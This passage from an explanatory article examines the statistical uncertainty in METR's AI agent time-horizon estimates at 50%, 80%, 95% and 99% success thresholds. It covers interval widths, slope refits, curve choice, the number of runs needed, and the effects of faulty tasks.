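The interval for the 80% horizon is much narrower in minutes than the interval for the 50% horizon, but only because the 80% horizon is shorter. A fair comparison uses the ratio of each interval's upper limit to its lower limit.

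A W of 15 is equivalent to only 60 independent runs with a 50% chance of success, though METR makes over a thousand runs per model on this suite. If those runs were all independent and the tasks evenly spread, W would be about 140. It's much lower because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome, as do runs of different tasks from the same family.

Adding tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than rerunning the same ones. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it reran five models on the original suite, and their 50% horizons changed by 5% to 35%. Those changes are much smaller than the confidence intervals, which extend by a factor of two or more in each direction. An unusually hard sample of tasks also lowers every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth trend than in any single model's horizon.

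The example also shows how uncertain an ordinary-looking slope can be. With S at 67, the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.62 to 1.10, which corresponds to horizon ratios from 9.3 down to 3.5.

### Whether the 80% horizon is really less certain

Whether an 80% horizon is less certain than a 50% one depends on where m lies. The 80% horizon is always less certain when m coincides with the 50% horizon, as in the example. The two are equally certain when m is halfway between them on the logarithmic axis, at the length where the agent succeeds two thirds of the time. If m lies at shorter tasks than that, the 80% horizon is more certain, contrary to what people usually assume.

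No task in METR's suite takes longer than thirty hours, so nearly all the information about a very strong model should come from tasks shorter than its 50% horizon.

Each interval width in the table is the upper limit divided by the lower. METR calculated the 50% widths by resampling tasks and runs. The 80% widths come from the error formula, scaled to match METR's 50% interval for each model and assuming tasks are evenly spread in log time up to thirty hours. The slopes are Zhao's for the middle four models, 0.86 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.6.

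| Model | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 50% width, TH1.0 | 50% width, TH1.1 | 80% width from the formula, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 min | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 121 min | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 11.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | – | 13 | 8 |

These calculations suggest that, as is usually claimed, 80% estimates are somewhat less certain than 50% estimates for models with horizons of up to a few hours. The difference nearly disappears for Opus 4.5 and reverses for Opus 4.6, whose 50% interval of 5 to 66 hours is wider than the calculated 80% interval. The reversal occurs at a 50% horizon of roughly four to seven hours, depending on the slope, and probably a little earlier in the real suite because it has relatively few long tasks.

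METR's published widths for the 50% horizon fit the first part of this account. They are narrowest for o3, which has plenty of tasks on either side of its horizon. The two versions of GPT-4 on TH1.1 have widths of 4.3 and 4.7, and their horizons are under four minutes, where the suite has few tasks. Doubling the number of tasks that take eight hours or more cut Opus 4.5's width from 11.5 to 4.3.

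The real intervals are also lopsided, which the formula can't reproduce. On TH1.0, Opus 4.5's upper limit was 4.4 times its estimate, and its estimate was 2.6 times its lower limit. When a resampled set of tasks gives a very shallow curve, the 50% crossing can fall far beyond thirty hours, where there is no data to constrain it.

Barry's robustness checks for METR also suggest that estimates are less certain at high success thresholds. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, and generally changed their 80% horizons by more. Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its 50% horizon fell by 40% and its 80% horizon by about 27%. Across the curves Barry tried, however, its 80% horizon varied more than its 50% horizon.

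### Intervals without a logistic curve

The error formula assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* dropped that assumption and estimated the success rate at each of many closely spaced task lengths by fitting a straight line to tasks of similar length. The lengths at which the data were consistent with a 50% success rate form a 95% confidence set for the horizon.

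The sets were generally a bit wider than METR's intervals. The method also gives no single best estimate, so the commenter plotted the median of each set. The same procedure would work for the 80% or 99% horizons, but it would need many tasks close to those lengths.

Near the top of the suite, a flexible curve may not produce a 50% horizon. When Barry added noise to the human task times and fitted a flexible local curve to Opus 4.6's results, the curve sometimes never fell to 50%. He could still calculate a noise-adjusted 80% horizon of 1 hour 23 minutes. Four parametric curves with his noise correction gave 80% horizons between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. This fairly narrow range reflects only the choice of curve, not the uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite.

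### Three slopes for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how far a single model's slope can move. METR's first estimates gave it a horizon ratio of nearly 11, with an interval for the 50% horizon from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Zhao's refits give much smaller ratios. (The 80% horizons in the last two rows follow from Zhao's fitted slopes.)

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | β |
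|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first release, TH1.0 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Zhao, TH1.0 | 132 min | 33 min | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Zhao, TH1.1 | 294 min | 52 min | 5.6 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same task suite, and their 80% horizons differ by only six minutes. Their ratios differ almost entirely because the 50% horizon is more than twice as long in METR's fit.

Some of that difference comes from the penalty METR later removed, but removing it cut 50% horizons by at most 20%, so the penalty can't explain the whole fall from 289 minutes to 132.

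Zhao also left out some runs and tasks, but this doesn't usually matter much. For o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on TH1.0, Zhao's 50% horizons are within about 15% of METR's. For Opus 4.5, Zhao's estimate is 54% lower than METR's, and Zhao doesn't reconcile the two figures.

A few long tasks might be responsible. *How to game the METR plot* attributes Opus 4.5's long horizon partly to its results on tasks of eight hours or more, and TH1.0 had only 14 of those. If Zhao's rules removed some of the model's successes on these tasks, the 50% horizon would fall a lot and the 80% horizon would change less, as the table shows. This is a guess, because checking it would require comparing the two sets of runs task by task.

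On TH1.1, which has 31 such tasks, Zhao's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 294 minutes, close to METR's 320. Their estimates for o3 differ more, at 188 minutes for Zhao and 121 for METR. The ratio of 5.6 therefore seems the best of the three for Opus 4.5, as it comes from the larger suite and a fit without the penalty.

Zhao gives no interval for β. If the error in β were as large as in the example above, β would lie between about 0.56 and 1.04, and the horizon ratio between 3.8 and 12. All three estimates fit inside that range, so Opus 4.5's original ratio of nearly 11 was weak evidence that the model differed from its predecessors.

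Fitting one shared slope to all models gives a steadier estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Sharing makes S much larger, which shrinks the second term of the error formula. Because the models all attempted the same tasks, the gain is smaller than it would be if their results were independent. If the models' true slopes differ, a shared slope gives a precise but wrong 80% horizon for models with unusual slopes.

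### How far the curves disagree at 95% and 99%

The error formula doesn't account for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong one. At 80% this matters fairly little, because most reasonable curves pass close to the same results. Far above 80%, the estimate depends largely on which type of curve is used.

For each curve, the table shows how many times shorter the horizon is at a higher threshold than at 50%. The constant-hazard curve always has a horizon ratio of 3.1, and the other curves all have a ratio of 6. The last column applies the curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

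| Curve | 80% | 95% | 99% | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 | 14 | 69 | 8.7 min |
| Logistic | 6 | 45 | 380 | 1.6 min |
| Weibull | 6 | 61 | 800 | 45 s |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 6 | 49 | 850 | 42 s |
| Cauchy | 6 | 3,700 | about 10¹⁸ | practically zero |

The logistic and Weibull curves give exactly the same 50% and 80% horizons, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. In Barry's tests, the two curves predicted held-out results about equally well, so METR's data give little reason to prefer either 99% horizon. The Cauchy curve allows for so many failures on easy tasks that its 99% horizon has no practical meaning.

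If reliability has a ceiling, a 99% horizon may not exist. Barry's ceiling of 99.5% allows one, but the human failure rates he had in mind would also allow a ceiling of exactly 99%. In that case, the curve would approach 99% as tasks get shorter but never reach it.

METR's suite also has few tasks of the length needed to settle the question. The logistic curve puts the ten-hour agent's 99% horizon at about a minute and a half, which is longer than the SWAA tasks but shorter than most HCAST tasks.

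### How many runs it takes to confirm 99%

Someone could skip the curve and test an agent on many tasks of one length. If the agent's true success rate were 99%, it would complete 299 independent runs without a failure only 5% of the time. An agent that does so has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 99%. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing at least 80% takes 14.

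A good agent can easily fail to meet this standard. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it's below some limit. The precision depends on the number of failures observed, and it takes about eight to estimate the rate to within a factor of two. At a failure rate of 1%, that means about 800 runs.

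These runs also have to be on different tasks for the result to apply to tasks of that length in general. Running one task 299 times would show only how reliable the agent is at that task. METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

### Faulty tasks and badly timed ones

At high thresholds, even a few broken tasks can change the result. Suppose a bug makes 2% of tasks of every length impossible. To reach 80% overall, an agent then has to succeed on 81.6% of the sound tasks, and to reach 95% it has to succeed on 96.9%. With a β of 0.86, the faults have these effects on the measured horizons:

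- the 50% horizon comes out about 5% too short;
- the 80% horizon comes out about 12% too short;
- the 95% horizon comes out about 45% too short;
- the 99% horizon doesn't exist, because even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98% of tasks.

A fault rate of 2% is quite plausible. When METR prepared TH1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third of the suite in total. It says these tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat the scoring program. Many of the faults were probably minor, and METR has now dealt with them, but it did so after the first results came out. Faults can also raise an agent's score if the scoring program accepts wrong answers.

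Human completion times are also hard to measure accurately for tasks near a 99% horizon, because these tasks are very short. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's usual setup also adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which could double the recorded length of a 20-second task but hardly affects an eight-hour one. For SWAA, METR had to build a separate web application to time people accurately.

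For much the same reasons, Kwa and colleagues don't report a 95% horizon. They say that measuring one would take very large sets of tasks that have "near-zero label noise" and cover the whole population they are meant to represent. On its page of current estimates, METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, and adds that very short tasks are harder to design and that the result would depend more on the choice of method.

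METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons. That may be right, but past trends are weak evidence for it. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, which assumes that success approaches 100% on short enough tasks. If models kept failing one easy task in 100 as they improved, their 50% horizons could keep doubling while a 99% horizon never appeared.

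### Three accounts of failure under one horizon

Pranay Mahendrakar's October 2026 preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* compares a constant hazard, steps that become less reliable as the agent works, and METR's logistic curve. In Zhao's summary, these three accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to the preprint's full title, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability does.

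In the calculations above, the constant hazard and Weibull curves give 99% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten for the same 50% horizon. If 50% horizons doubled every four months, a tenfold difference would amount to more than a year of progress. A forecast of when agents will do hour-long tasks with 99% reliability therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

Mahendrakar recommends attempting each task repeatedly and reporting how success rates vary across tasks. METR reports, for example, that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completes might get much more reliable work from it on two-hour tasks than its 80% horizon suggests.

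METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, which is too few to show how reliably the agent completes it. Even six successes in six runs rule out only success rates below about 61%, at 95% confidence. Over six runs, a task that GPT-5 completes 90% of the time would usually have the same kind of record, mixed or perfect, as one it completes 99% of the time. Telling the two apart would take dozens or hundreds of runs.
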